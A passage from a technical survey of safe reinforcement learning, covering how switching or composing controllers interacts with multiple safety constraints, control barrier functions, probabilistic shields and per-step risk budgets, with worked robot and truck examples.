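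Lin and colleagues prove that the emergency controller's learned values converge to the correct ones with probability 1. They also prove convergence for the regular controller, assuming its estimates stay bounded. If some emergency policy can keep the system safe whatever the regular controller does, then the emergency policy that is best under the limiting values always keeps the system in the safe set.

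The paper acknowledges that this result doesn't cover training or a policy obtained after finitely many steps. Training must keep returning to every combination of safe state, regular action and emergency action, including the dangerous ones. The algorithm also replaces its stored emergency action only when another scores better by more than a fixed margin. It can therefore settle on an action that is slightly worse than the best one, and the safety result doesn't apply to that slightly worse action.

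The experiments used a small grid and a simplified driving task. In both, the learned controllers had zero probability of entering an unsafe state within 60 decisions, while two competing algorithms had high probabilities. But Shield, one of the two emergency actions, blocks every dangerous move by construction. The tests therefore show that the algorithm learns to use a perfect shield, but they don't measure how well it does when every emergency action carries some risk.

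In that harder case, the convergence proof doesn't compare the new pair of controllers with any existing pair. Suppose braking has a 99% chance of keeping a robot safe at each step, whatever the regular controller does. Swerving has a 99.9% chance if the regular controller drives slowly and a 90% chance if it drives fast. The worst-case objective selects braking. If the robot already had a slow regular controller and an emergency controller that swerves, replacing the swerve with the brake would raise its risk from 0.1% to 1% per step and lower its chance of staying safe for 100 steps from 90% to 37%.

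## Keeping every constraint no riskier at once

The switching theorem compares controllers by a single number, but the delivery robot has both a collision risk and an overheating risk, and a switch that lowers one may raise the other. If the designer merges the two risks into one number, the theorem guarantees only that the merged number won't increase. Keeping each risk from increasing requires a stricter switching rule.

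### Merging before and after looking ahead

Suppose the robot leaves the lobby and reaches x or y with equal chance. Each pair below lists the collision risk first and the overheating risk second.

| Controller | Risks at x | Risks at y | Risks from the lobby |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.4, 0) | (0, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.2) |
| B | (0, 0.3) | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.15) |
| Smaller maximum in each state | (0, 0.3) | (0, 0.4) | (0, 0.35) |

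A robot that always follows the controller with the smaller maximum risk picks B at x, where B's risk is 0.3 and A's is 0.4, and A at y, where A's risk is 0.4 and B's is 0.5. From the lobby, the robot's maximum risk is 0.35, higher than A's 0.2 and B's 0.25.

The switching proof fails here because the maximum of several risks-to-go can't be computed recursively from the maxima at the next states. A's maximum is 0.4 at both x and y, but only 0.2 from the lobby, because A risks collisions at one of these states and overheating at the other. The choices at x and y lower the average of the two maxima from 0.4 to 0.35, but the maximum from the lobby can be much smaller than that average, as it is for both A and B.

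If the designer instead merges the costs within each step and then looks ahead, the merged cost is an ordinary per-step risk and the theorem applies. With an equally weighted sum, A and B each have a risk of 0.40 from the lobby, and the combined controller has a risk of 0.35. Taking the larger cost at each step gives the same three figures, because each controller risks only one kind of harm in each state.

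The overheating risk still rises to 0.35, from 0.2 under A and 0.15 under B, but the merged guarantee caps it at 0.40. Costs are never negative, so no single constraint's risk can exceed the merged risk. If 0.40 is within every constraint's limit, the designer needs no further guarantee. This cap doesn't hold for the Constraint Aggregation Function, because its normalised smooth maximum can understate the worst violation.

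### Switching only where one controller dominates

A more cautious rule uses A wherever it is no worse than B on either constraint, and B everywhere else. Suppose A's action in state s always leads to state t, at no immediate cost.

| State | Risks under A | Risks under B | Controller the rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | (0, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.4) | A |
| t | (0, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.3) | B |

A dominates B in s, so the robot takes A's action. In t, A has a higher overheating risk than B and no longer dominates it, so the robot switches back to B. The robot's risks from s are (0.5, 0.3), and its collision risk is five times what it would have been if it had followed B throughout.

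This can't happen with a single constraint, because if A is not at least as safe as B in t, then B is safer and returning to it does no harm. With two constraints, each controller can be worse than the other on one of them, and the rule then returns to B without checking whether that raises the collision risk.

### A test against a baseline

A rule that does work treats B as a baseline. The robot may depart from B only for an action that is no riskier on any constraint, assuming that it returns to B immediately afterwards. If $J_k^B$ and $Q_k^B$ are B's risk-to-go and action risk for constraint $k$, the robot may take action $a$ in state $s$ if

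$$Q_k^B(s,a) \le J_k^B(s) \quad \text{for every } k.$$

Let $\sigma$ be a controller that takes only B's own actions and actions that pass this test, and let $T_\sigma^k$ be its risk recursion for constraint $k$. Then in every state

$$(T_\sigma^k J_k^B)(s) = Q_k^B(s,\sigma(s)) \le J_k^B(s).$$

As in the switching proof, applying the monotone recursion repeatedly gives $J_k^\sigma \le J_k^B$. The argument works for each constraint separately, so $\sigma$ is no riskier than B on any of them, from any state, however often it departs from B.

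In the example, A's action leads from s to t, where B's risks are (0.5, 0.3), so those are the action's risks under B. B's own risks at s are (0.1, 0.4). The test rejects the action because its collision risk of 0.5 exceeds B's 0.1.

Because the proofs are separate, the constraints don't need a common unit or even a common risk measure. The designer could use a discounted expected cost for heat and an undiscounted probability of failure for collisions.

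A baseline that chooses at random needs a more general test. Suppose B tosses a coin between actions with risks (1, 0) and (0, 1), so its own risks are (0.5, 0.5). Neither action passes alone. With one constraint, at least one of B's actions would have to pass, since they can't all be above their average. The general test applies to the new controller's probabilities:

$$\sum_a \sigma(a \mid s)\,Q_k^B(s,a) \le J_k^B(s) \quad \text{for every } k.$$

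B's own coin toss satisfies this version. For expected costs, the inequalities are linear in the probabilities, so a linear program can find the mixture that satisfies them and performs best on the task.

### What the test rejects

The test becomes harder to pass as the designer adds constraints, just as dominance ranks fewer pairs. Suppose a state has ten alternative actions, each equally likely to be better or worse than the baseline on each of several independent constraints. At least one action passes in 99.9% of states with one constraint, but in only 27% with five. The test also rejects any action that increases the risk on one constraint, however much it reduces the risk on the others.

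Some of the departures from the baseline that the test rejects would lower every risk measured from the starting state. In the lobby example with A as the baseline, B is worse on one constraint at x and on the other at y, so the test never allows the robot to use B's risks in place of A's. But a robot that always uses B at x, and at y uses A 22% of the time and B otherwise, has risks of (0.195, 0.194) from the lobby, slightly below A's (0.2, 0.2) on both constraints. The test excludes this controller because the robot must also be no riskier from x and from y. Whether that is a drawback depends on the specification, since a lower average risk from the lobby may not be enough if a person standing at y must also be protected.

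The test also assumes that the robot returns to B after one step, so it rejects plans that help only if the robot keeps following them. In state s, always following A has risks (0, 0.4), which is better than B, but the test rejects A's first action.

If A dominates B in the current state, the robot can switch to A and stay with it. Its risks from then on are A's, which are no higher than B's. It may switch again later if the new controller dominates the one in use. The proof is the same as for a robot that keeps its current part, with one inequality for each constraint.

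With this method, the robot has to remember which controller it is using, and it may act differently on two visits to the same state. It also can't return to B in t, even if overheating has become the more urgent problem. Neither method permits everything the other does. The baseline test may permit a single slow step even when no available controller dominates B, while switching and staying allows the robot to follow A from s.

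### When the risk must be zero

A controller can't trade risk on one constraint for risk on another if the specification allows no failures at all. Since risks are never negative, their sum or maximum is zero exactly when each is zero, so it doesn't matter whether the designer merges them before or after looking ahead.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, study this case. A set of states is controlled-invariant if some policy can keep the robot inside it forever, whatever chance does. Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest such set that contains no failure state. The safe actions in a state $s$ of this set are

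$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{a : \text{every possible next state is in } \Omega^*\}.$$

A perfect safety filter passes every safe action unchanged and replaces any other action with a safe one. A robot that starts in $\Omega^*$ and acts through this filter never fails, even during training.

Oh and colleagues also prove that the best policy with the filter earns the same reward as the best safe policy. A policy that chooses only safe actions passes through the filter unchanged, so it loses no reward. The robot carries out only safe actions whatever a learned policy proposes, so no filtered policy can earn more than the best safe one. Standard learning algorithms still converge, because the filtered environment is also a Markov decision process. The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and that the transition probabilities and the filter don't change over time.

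With a perfect filter, the robot can safely switch controllers on a timer or pick one at random at every step, as long as the filter checks the final action. Averaging two actions after the filter has approved them is still dangerous, as it was when the robot averaged steering left and steering right around the trolley.

The experiments used a simulated car in two tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. In one it drove to a goal among pillars, and in the other it circled quickly inside a square wall. Both filters tested rely on a learned fallback policy:

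- The rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and passes the action only if the car reaches a known safe state, such as a stop, within a fixed time. It had no violations in five training runs per task.
- The value filter uses a neural network's estimate of whether the car is safe. It had some violations, but fewer than two methods that trained without a filter.

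Final rewards with filters matched or exceeded those without, so a filter need not reduce reward in tasks like these, but neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense. The rollout filter can block a safe action if its fallback policy is poor or its time limit is too short, and its guarantee depends on an accurate simulator. Oh and colleagues note that exact calculation becomes impractical above about six continuous state dimensions, while the benchmark has more than 40 observation dimensions.

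Requiring *every* possible next state to be safe can also leave $\Omega^*$ empty. This happens, for example, if a visitor may step in front of the robot at any moment and make contact unavoidable. The designer then has to accept a nonzero risk limit, under which individually acceptable controllers can't be combined as freely.

### Safe for each constraint, but not for both

If the failure states include every state that violates any constraint, a single calculation of $\Omega^*$ covers all the constraints. Designers often prefer to calculate a safe set for each constraint separately because the smaller problems are easier, but a state in all the sets may have no single action that is safe for every constraint.

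Suppose the robot's motor is almost at its rated temperature as the robot rolls down a ramp towards a trolley. Braking would avoid the trolley but overheat the motor, while coasting would keep the motor from overheating but hit the trolley. The state belongs to both safe sets because each constraint has an action that satisfies it, but the robot will still violate one of them because no action satisfies both.

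With finitely many states, the designer can repair the intersection by deleting states like this one, then repeatedly deleting any state that no longer has an action guaranteed to stay in the remaining set, until no more need deleting. The remaining states are the correct $\Omega^*$ for both constraints. They may exclude the upper part of the ramp, where the robot was already going too fast.

The same conflict arises with control barrier functions, which engineers use to describe safe sets for continuously moving systems. A barrier function $b(x)$ is non-negative inside the safe set. In every state of the set, some permitted input $u$ must satisfy

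$$\dot b(x,u) \ge -\alpha\big(b(x)\big),$$

where $\dot b$ is the rate at which $b$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The closer the robot is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach it. A safety filter chooses the input closest to the task controller's proposal that satisfies the inequality. With several barrier functions it must satisfy several inequalities at once, and there may be no such input.

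*Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (Breeden and Panagou, 2022) gives an example with two walls that meet in a corner. The robot's position $(q_1,q_2)$ must satisfy $q_1+\gamma q_2\le 0$ and $q_1-\gamma q_2\le 0$. Here $\gamma$ sets the angle of the corner. The robot can accelerate by at most 1 in each coordinate direction.

Take $\gamma=1$, and suppose the robot is at $(-0.25, 0)$ and moving towards the corner at speed 1. It can avoid the first wall by braking and steering away from it at the same time. This reduces the rate of change of $q_1+q_2$ by 2 per unit of time, so the robot stops approaching the wall after a distance of $1/(2\times 2)=0.25$, just in time. By symmetry, it can also avoid the second wall if it ignores the first. But avoiding both walls requires $q_1 \le 0$, as adding the two constraints shows. Stopping along $q_1$ takes a distance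 of 0.5, and the robot has only 0.25, so it has to cross at least one wall.

### Finding and repairing conflicts

Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025) state in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* that, with an unlimited input, inequalities linear in that input conflict if and only if some non-negative weighted sum of them cancels the input and leaves a false statement. For example, $u-0.2\ge 0$ and $-0.1-u\ge 0$ add up to $-0.3\ge 0$, so no input satisfies both.

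They use this test to prove that upper and lower limits on several quantities never conflict if the robot's inputs can influence each quantity independently. The only terms that can cancel are those from the upper and lower limits on the same quantity, and the gap between those limits is positive. The result doesn't cover limits on the input, which cause the conflict at the corner, since the robot could always avoid both walls with unlimited acceleration.

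Breeden and Panagou account for input limits. They call two barrier functions non-interfering if the direction of acceleration that helps most with one constraint never makes the other worse. For the two walls, this holds when $\gamma \le 1$. The designer can then construct each barrier function as if the robot had less acceleration than it has, and the unused acceleration guarantees that some permitted input satisfies both inequalities.

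For example, at distance $d$ from the corner with $\gamma=0.75$, the reserve lowers the permitted speed from $\sqrt{3.5d}$ to about $\sqrt{1.66d}$. Braking straight then takes $0.83d$ instead of $1.75d$, so the robot can stop in time. However, it has to approach the corner more slowly, even where one wall alone would have allowed a higher speed.

When barrier functions interfere, the algorithm looks for states where the constraints conflict, adds a barrier function that excludes those states, and repeats. With $\gamma=1.25$, one additional barrier function on $q_1$ is enough. In a simulation of a rotating body whose sensitive instrument must not point in either of two directions, the algorithm added two barrier functions. If the algorithm finishes with a non-empty set, the robot can stay in that set, but there is no proof that the algorithm always finishes with one.

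A designer can also check for conflicts before deployment. Tan and Dimarogonas (2022), in *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems*, cover the safe set with cubes. At the centre of each cube, their algorithm finds the input that satisfies all the inequalities with the largest margin. A negative margin proves a conflict, while a positive margin, together with a bound on how quickly the inequalities change, proves that the same input works throughout a neighbourhood of the centre. The algorithm then divides the remaining region into smaller cubes and repeats the check.

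Its answer is correct if it finishes, and it always finishes if every state has an input with some margin. But the number of cubes grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With ten divisions per variable, six variables require a million cubes.

Merging the barrier functions leaves the filter with only one inequality. *Composition of Control Barrier Functions With Differing Relative Degrees for Safety* (Rabiee and Hoagg, 2023) merges them with a smooth minimum. It includes the input limits by treating the input as part of the state and giving each limit its own barrier function. The merged function must still satisfy the barrier condition, so merging alone doesn't remove conflicts between constraints. Cohen and colleagues point out that early work on merging did not address this problem.

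### Joining safe sets is easier

A robot that can stay in each of two safe sets forever can also stay in their union, though it may not be able to stay in their intersection. If controller A keeps it in one set and controller B keeps it in the other, it can stay in the union by following the controller for whichever set it starts in. *SafeSpace* (Ong, van Wijk et al., 2026) uses this fact to enlarge the region in which a spacecraft with weak thrusters can operate safely. Every set it joins must already satisfy all the safety constraints.

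The goal is a filter whose commands vary continuously, without abrupt switches between controllers. The method builds on *Combinatorial Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a framework for combining constraints with "and", "or" and "at least r of p". The barrier function with the largest value identifies a set the robot is in, and an extra variable relaxes the inequalities for barrier functions with smaller values.

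Where two barrier functions tie for largest, neither inequality is relaxed, so the robot needs an input that satisfies both. Keeping the commands continuous therefore still requires a weaker form of compatibility between the constraints. A robot allowed to switch abruptly could pick one of the controllers.

In simulations of attitude control and station keeping, joining several sets gave the spacecraft a much larger operating region than a standard barrier function did.

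### Combining policies with "and", "or" and "not"

The methods so far combine controllers for a fixed specification. In *Run-Time Task Composition with Safety Semantics*, Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2024) aim to let an operator change the specification without retraining. In their example, a waste truck must reach a plant that handles both its types of waste, and must avoid residential areas when its load is hazardous. They train a policy for each type of zone and one for avoiding residential areas, six in total, and combine them as needed.

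Each policy comes with a table of values $Q(s,g,a)$, the total reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then heading for goal $g$ as well as possible. To combine two tasks, the truck uses the larger of their values for "task 1 or task 2" and the smaller for "task 1 and task 2". It then picks the goal and action with the highest combined value.

Leahy and colleagues define two kinds of safety. A *minimum-violation* path reaches the goal while entering as few unwanted regions as possible, where all unwanted regions count as equally bad. A *prioritized-safety* path never enters certain named regions and enters as few of the others as possible.

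The training penalties grow by a large factor from each type of violation to the next. This factor is at least the length of the longest route the truck might need, so any detour is better than a worse type of violation. A weighted sum can reproduce strict priorities here because route lengths are bounded and violation counts are whole numbers.

For minimum violation, they prove that "and", "or" and "not" all give the intended behaviour. They assume that actions have deterministic outcomes, that every trained policy is optimal, and that the tasks differ only in their rewards. For "and", they also assume that some goal satisfies both tasks. These conditions remove the conflict between the policies because every table assigns the same penalties to regions along the way, so any two tables give the same best route to a goal that satisfies both tasks.

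With prioritized safety, this agreement no longer holds, because a policy that avoids region C and a policy that avoids region D assign different penalties to the same route. Combining the two policies can make the truck go back and forth forever. For example, suppose three roads lead from a junction to the goal, through C, D and E. The penalty is 1 for each step, 10 for entering an ordinary unwanted region, and 100 for entering a forbidden one.

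| Road from the junction | Cost if only C is forbidden | Cost if only D is forbidden | Cost if both are forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through C | 102 | 12 | 102 |
| Through D | 12 | 102 | 102 |
| Through E | 17 | 17 | 17 |

The truck should take the road through E. After one step along that road, however, both tables give a cost of 16 for continuing and 13 for turning back (1 for the step back to the junction and 12 for the best road from there), so the truck turns back.

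One step along the road through C, the cost of continuing is 101 in one table and 11 in the other, and the cost of turning back again is 13 in both. The truck compares the worse figure for each choice, 101 and 13, and turns back there too. The same happens on the road through D, so it never reaches the goal. Each table's figures are correct only if the truck later follows the best route for that table, and the two tables have different best routes. The dominance rule failed for a similar reason, since its comparison in s was correct only if the robot continued with A.

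Leahy and colleagues found loops of this kind in a grid they designed to provoke them. The simpler of their two remedies is to use only one avoidance policy at a time, trained to avoid all the necessary regions at once. In the grid, a policy trained to avoid both C and D took the route through E. The other remedy is to store extra routes that may pass through certain regions, which works if the designer knows in advance which regions might be needed. Even then, the proof for prioritized safety covers only cases in which some route avoids all the forbidden regions.

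They demonstrated the method in two grid worlds and a physics simulation with continuous actions. Combinations of avoidance policies often worked without either remedy. But the evidence from the learned policies is mainly example routes, made with the best policies they selected from four training runs, so it doesn't show how often a combined policy enters a forbidden region.

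## Why controllers within a risk limit can exceed it together

A robot can switch freely between controllers when its filter allows no risk. Under a positive risk limit, switching can exceed the limit even if every controller meets it alone. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a five-state example.

Suppose the delivery robot leaves the lobby and enters the east or west corridor with equal probability. In either corridor, it can wait for a trolley to pass, which is always safe, or dash ahead, which always causes a collision. The risk limit is 0.5.

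| Policy | In the east corridor | In the west corridor | Probability of a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dash | Wait | 0.5 |
| 2 | Wait | Dash | 0.5 |
| Combined | Dash | Dash | 1 |

Policies 1 and 2 both meet the limit, but the combined policy collides in every run. It acts like policy 1 in every run through the east corridor and like policy 2 in every run through the west, so an observer who watched a single run couldn't tell it from a policy that meets the limit.

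This doesn't contradict the switching theorem. A robot that follows the policy with the lowest risk-to-go waits in both corridors, so it is no riskier than either policy and meets any limit that one of them meets. The combined policy instead follows the riskier policy in each corridor. A limit on risk from the lobby allows this because it doesn't restrict the risk in each corridor separately. Policy 1, for example, has a risk of 1 in the east corridor and meets the limit only because its risk in the west corridor is 0.

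### What a shield can guarantee

Engineers often want to enforce a limit without analysing the policy, especially if the policy is still learning. Heck and colleagues define a shield as a function that takes the history of the run and the policy's proposed choice, and returns the choice that the robot carries out. A choice is an action or a probability for each action. Typically, the shield returns either the proposal itself or a replacement that uses only the safest actions, those that keep the lowest achievable probability of failure unchanged.

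Ideally, a shield would have two properties:

- *Strong safety* means that, whatever policy the robot proposes, the shielded policy fails with a probability no higher than the limit.
- *Strong permissiveness* means that every policy that already meets the limit passes through the shield unchanged.

If the limit is zero, the perfect safety filter from the previous section has both.

Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state process in which no shield is both safe and strongly permissive. The corridor example proves this for a limit of 0.5. If the robot proposes the combined policy, a safe shield has to block the dash in at least one corridor. If it blocks the dash in the east, it also blocks policy 1, because the history and the proposal are the same under policy 1 and the combined policy. If it blocks the dash in the west, it blocks policy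 2 for the same reason. Policies 1 and 2 both meet the limit, so the shield isn't strongly permissive.

Changing only the first step adapts the example to other limits. For a limit of 0.1, the first step causes a failure with probability 0.05, leads to the corridor problem with probability 0.1, and otherwise ends the run safely. The total risk is then at most 0.1 exactly when the risk within the corridor problem is at most 0.5.

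More memory or computing power wouldn't help the shield, because the limit applies to all the runs a policy could produce and the shield receives only one. An engineer who had the whole policy in advance could calculate its failure probability and accept or reject it, but would have to repeat the calculation after every training update.

### Why a local rule gives no global guarantee

A common practical answer is the delta-shield, which compares each action with the safest one available. Let $J_{\min}(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of failure from state $s$, and $Q_{\min}(s,a)$ the lowest achievable after taking action $a$. For some $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the shield passes the action if

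$$\delta\, Q_{\min}(s,a) \le J_{\min}(s).$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, for example, an action may at most double the lowest achievable risk.

Suppose the robot passes three doors. At each of the first two, it can use a safe route or a shortcut that fails with probability 0.1. At the third, every route fails with probability 0.1. From every door, the lowest achievable risk is therefore 0.1, and taking one shortcut raises it to $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$. The shield allows the first shortcut because 0.19 is less than double the lowest risk, and it allows the second for the same reason. A robot that takes both shortcuts fails with probability $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$, which exceeds a limit of 0.2. With ten such shortcuts before the last door, the risk would be about 0.69.

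The rule compares each action only with the alternatives at that door, so it ignores risk the robot has already taken. It can also be far too strict. If the robot can avoid failure entirely, $J_{\min}$ is zero, and the shield blocks every action with any risk, whatever $\delta$ is. An additive version, which permits a fixed increase in risk instead of a fixed ratio, avoids this strictness but still ignores earlier risk.

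### Keeping a tally of risk

A shield can instead add up the risk as the run proceeds. Heck and colleagues define the *incurred risk* of a run as

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h_k)\,\big[Q_{\min}(s_k,d_k) - J_{\min}(s_k)\big].$$

Here $d_k$ is the possibly random choice at step $k$, and $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of the run up to that step. Each term is how much a choice raises the lowest achievable risk, weighted by how likely the robot was to face that choice.

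Their *optimistic shield* accepts a proposal as long as the incurred risk stays within the limit minus the lowest achievable risk at the start. At the three doors with a limit of 0.2, this allowance is $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$. Suppose the policy tosses a coin at the first door to choose between the shortcut and the safe route. The lowest achievable risk rises from 0.1 to $0.5 \times 0.19 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.145$. The incurred risk is therefore 0.045, which is within the allowance, so the shield accepts the coin toss.

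Heck and colleagues' calculation stops there, but it is useful to continue it. Suppose the policy always takes the second shortcut.

| Choice | Probability of facing it | Rise in lowest achievable risk | Incurred risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss at the first door | 1 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Second shortcut, after taking the first | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.0405 |
| Second shortcut, after the safe route | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.045 |

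No single run includes both of the last two rows, so no run's tally exceeds 0.09, and the shield blocks nothing. But the policy as a whole incurs all three amounts, which total 0.1305. Its probability of failure is 0.2305, above the limit.

The optimistic shield is strongly permissive, because a single run's tally never exceeds the policy's total, and a policy that meets the limit has a total within the allowance. Its safety guarantee is much weaker. It guarantees only that the robot's choices in any single run are consistent with some policy that meets the limit. This is also true of the combined policy in the corridors, which the optimistic shield allows.

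The *pessimistic shield* starts from the highest possible risk, 0.271 at the three doors. The policy must first make choices that reduce this by $0.271 - 0.2 = 0.071$. The coin toss reduces it by only 0.0405, to $0.5 \times 0.271 + 0.5 \times 0.19 = 0.2305$, so the shield blocks the toss and the robot takes the safe route. This lowers the highest possible risk to 0.19, and the shield can then allow the second shortcut.

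This shield is strongly safe. If it ever allows a choice that isn't one of the safest, the reductions on that run alone are large enough to keep the whole policy within the limit, whatever happens on other runs. If it allows only the safest choices, the robot has the lowest achievable risk. However, the shield also blocks many policies that comply with the limit. In the corridors it never allows a dash, so it interferes with both policy 1 and policy 2.

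### Saturated shields and how to build them

Some safe shields between these two extremes allow more. In the corridors, a shield could cap the probability of a dash at $p$ in the east and $1-p$ in the west. The robot's collision probability is then at most $0.5p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5$. Heck and colleagues call such a shield *saturated*, because no safe shield allows every policy that it allows and at least one more. They prove that a saturated shield always exists. There are usually many, and in this example the designer has to choose $p$.

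Two safe shields can be unsafe when combined into one that allows any choice either of them allows. If one shield allows dashes only in the east and the other only in the west, the combined shield allows them in both, and the robot may collide with probability 1. The designer can instead allow only the choices that both shields allow, which is safe but here rules out every dash.

To build a permissive shield, Heck and colleagues start with one that allows only the safest actions and go through a log of choices the policy has proposed. For each choice, they calculate the failure probability of the worst policy possible under the shield if it also allowed that choice. They add the choice only if this probability is within the limit. If the log lists the eastern dash before the western one, allowing the eastern dash brings the worst case to 0.5. Allowing the western dash too would bring it to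 1, so the shield adds only the eastern dash. If the log lists them in the opposite order, the shield adds only the western dash.

The same method works without an existing log if the shield changes only between runs. The shield initially blocks any new choice that isn't among the safest, and may allow it from the next run on.

Updating the shield within a run breaks the guarantee. Suppose every run starts with the strictest shield. In a run through the east corridor, the policy proposes a dash, the check computes a worst case of 0.5, and the shield immediately allows the dash. In a run through the west corridor, the same check leads the shield to allow a dash there. Each resulting shield is safe on its own, but the robot collides in every run because chance determines which permission the shield adds.

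### How the shields performed

Heck and colleagues tested the shields in a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit, a power-management problem, and two drone-delivery grids, the larger with about 87,000 states. The table gives results for an agent trained only for task reward, with a risk limit of 0.2. Each cell after the second column gives the probability of failure, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

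| Environment | Failure without a shield | Zero-risk shield | Additive delta-shield | Shield updated between runs | Shield built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 0.125 | 0, 2% | 0.125, 74% | 0.125, 94% | 0.125, 97% |
| Power management | 0.479 | 0, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.062, 87% | 0.097, 91% |
| Small drone grid | 0.240 | 0, 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.160, 54% | 0.200, 66% |
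| Large drone grid | 0.912 | 0, 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.197, 73% | 0.200, 74% |

The additive delta-shield exceeded the risk limit in two environments, where it intervened so little that the failure rate didn't change. But in the large drone grid, it met the limit and allowed more choices than the shields with a guarantee. A well-tuned local rule can evidently work, but the designer has to verify the result separately for each policy.

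The optimistic shield did badly. In the slippery corridor, with a limit of 0.05, an agent acting at random failed with probability 0.731 with the shield and 0.733 without it. The pessimistic shield allowed practically no more than the zero-risk shield in any environment.

The shields built from logs improve on the zero-risk shield only if the agent repeats the same histories. With the random agent in the small drone grid, a log of a million steps gave almost no gain, probably because the agent seldom produced the same history twice. A version that considers only the current state allowed 81% of this agent's choices, compared with 72% for the zero-risk shield, and kept the failure probability at 0.027. For the agents trained on reward, however, ignoring the history often made the shield much stricter. All the shields require the transition probabilities. The slowest handled about 700 decisions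 per second.

### A risk budget for every step

Another way to enforce a limit is to divide it among the steps before the run begins. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) does this with a task policy, which is optimised for reward, and a backup policy $B$, which minimises the probability of ever breaking the safety rule. The rule can concern a sequence of events, such as returning to the surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, because the state records how much of the sequence has occurred.

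Let $Q^B(s,a)$ be the action risk under the backup policy, here a probability of failure. At step $t$, the shield passes the task policy's action if $Q^B(s_t,a) < \varepsilon_t$; otherwise, the backup policy acts. The per-step budgets $\varepsilon_t$ must sum to at most the overall limit $\nu$. Their theorem states that if the backup policy's own risk is below $\nu$ from every starting state, the shielded robot fails with probability at most $\nu$, whatever the task policy proposes.

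In the proof, $t$ is the last step at which the task policy acts. From then on the robot follows the backup policy, so its risk is below $\varepsilon_t$. The proof adds up the budgets for the steps before $t$. If the task policy never acts, the risk is that of the backup policy.

This reasoning leaves out failures that occur earlier while the backup policy is acting. Suppose the limit is 0.2 and each of two steps has a budget of 0.1. At the first step the shield rejects the task policy's proposal, and the backup policy's action fails with probability 0.18. At the second step the backup policy would be perfectly safe, but the task policy proposes an action with a risk of 0.09, which the shield passes. All the conditions of the theorem hold, yet the total risk is

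$$0.18 + 0.82 \times 0.09 = 0.2538.$$

A corrected bound follows from tracking the backup policy's risk-to-go $J^B$ in the robot's current state, with a failure counting as 1. When the backup policy acts, the average of this number doesn't change. When the task policy acts at step $t$, the average afterwards is $Q^B(s_t,a)$, so it rises by less than $\varepsilon_t$. The probability of having failed is never more than the average, which gives

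$$\mathbb{P}(\text{failure}) \le J^B(s_0) + \sum_t \varepsilon_t.$$

The original conclusion is therefore correct if the backup policy never fails when run from the initial state. Otherwise, the designer must subtract the policy's initial risk from the limit before dividing the rest. In the example, that leaves 0.02 for the two steps combined. The designer could also count only the increase $Q^B(s_t,a) - J^B(s_t)$ for each action, which is enough for the proof.

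Step budgets work where the optimistic shield fails because they are the same on every branch, so bad luck in one corridor can't free up an allowance that the robot has also used in the other. They are also strict enough that the shield blocks both policy 1 and policy 2, since a dash has a risk of 1 and no budget within a limit of 0.5 permits it.

ProbShield, an earlier method that Goodall and Belardinelli compare with theirs, makes the policy divide its risk allowance among the possible next states before chance determines which one occurs. In the lobby, policy 1 could assign a risk of 1 to the east corridor and 0 to the west, for an average of 0.5. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the policy has to output more than its next action. But the robot must learn how to divide the risk as well as how to act, which is harder with many actions and next states.

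### Choosing the budgets

Dividing a 5% risk limit equally over 100 steps leaves only 0.05% for each. If the run has no fixed length, the budgets must shrink from step to step. One series that Goodall and Belardinelli suggest gives 61% of the total to the first step and 0.6% to the tenth.

They describe a less cautious rule that starts with the whole limit, subtracts only the immediate risk of each step, and adjusts the remainder given that the robot has survived. These budgets need not add up to the limit, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Suppose the limit is 0.6 and an action is equally likely to lead to x, where failure is certain but comes later, or to y, where the backup policy is safe. The action's risk is 0.5, but its immediate risk is 0, so the robot still has a budget of 0.6 at y. If it takes another action there with a risk of 0.5, the total risk is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$.

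The shield may also check only a fixed number of steps ahead. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that any action whose eventual risk reaches the budget already reaches it within this horizon. That is reasonable for a car that can no longer stop before an obstacle, but less so for hazards whose risk accumulates slowly. For example, a constant risk of 0.1% per step takes 52 steps to reach a 5% budget, so a check over 50 steps would miss it.

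With known transition probabilities, the method earned more reward than ProbShield in all four environments in which they compared the two.

| Environment | Risk limit | Failure rate, RECREG | Failure rate, ProbShield | Reward, RECREG | Reward, ProbShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 4% | 4.9% | 1.0% | −21.4 | −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 5% | 0% | 2.2% | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colour bomb | 1% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 26.3 | 19.0 |
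| Mini Pacman | 1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.995 | 0.966 |

Each method exceeded the limit once, by about the reported margin of error, so the table doesn't establish that either guarantee failed.

### Scoring whole policies with TRAM

It is tempting to calculate each controller's risk once and reuse the number in every state. Chehade, Bedi and colleagues, in *TRAM*, do this for robots whose safety requirements change after training, for example when an operator marks a new no-go zone. They start from a library of source policies trained only for reward. For each source $j$, they calculate a risk $\rho_j$ from the share of discounted time that it spends in each state and action over a whole run. In state $s$, the robot takes the action $a$ with the highest value of

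$$\max_j \big[\,G_j(s,a) - c\,\rho_j\,\big],$$

where $G_j(s,a)$ is the expected reward for taking action $a$ and then following source $j$, and $c$ is the weight on risk.

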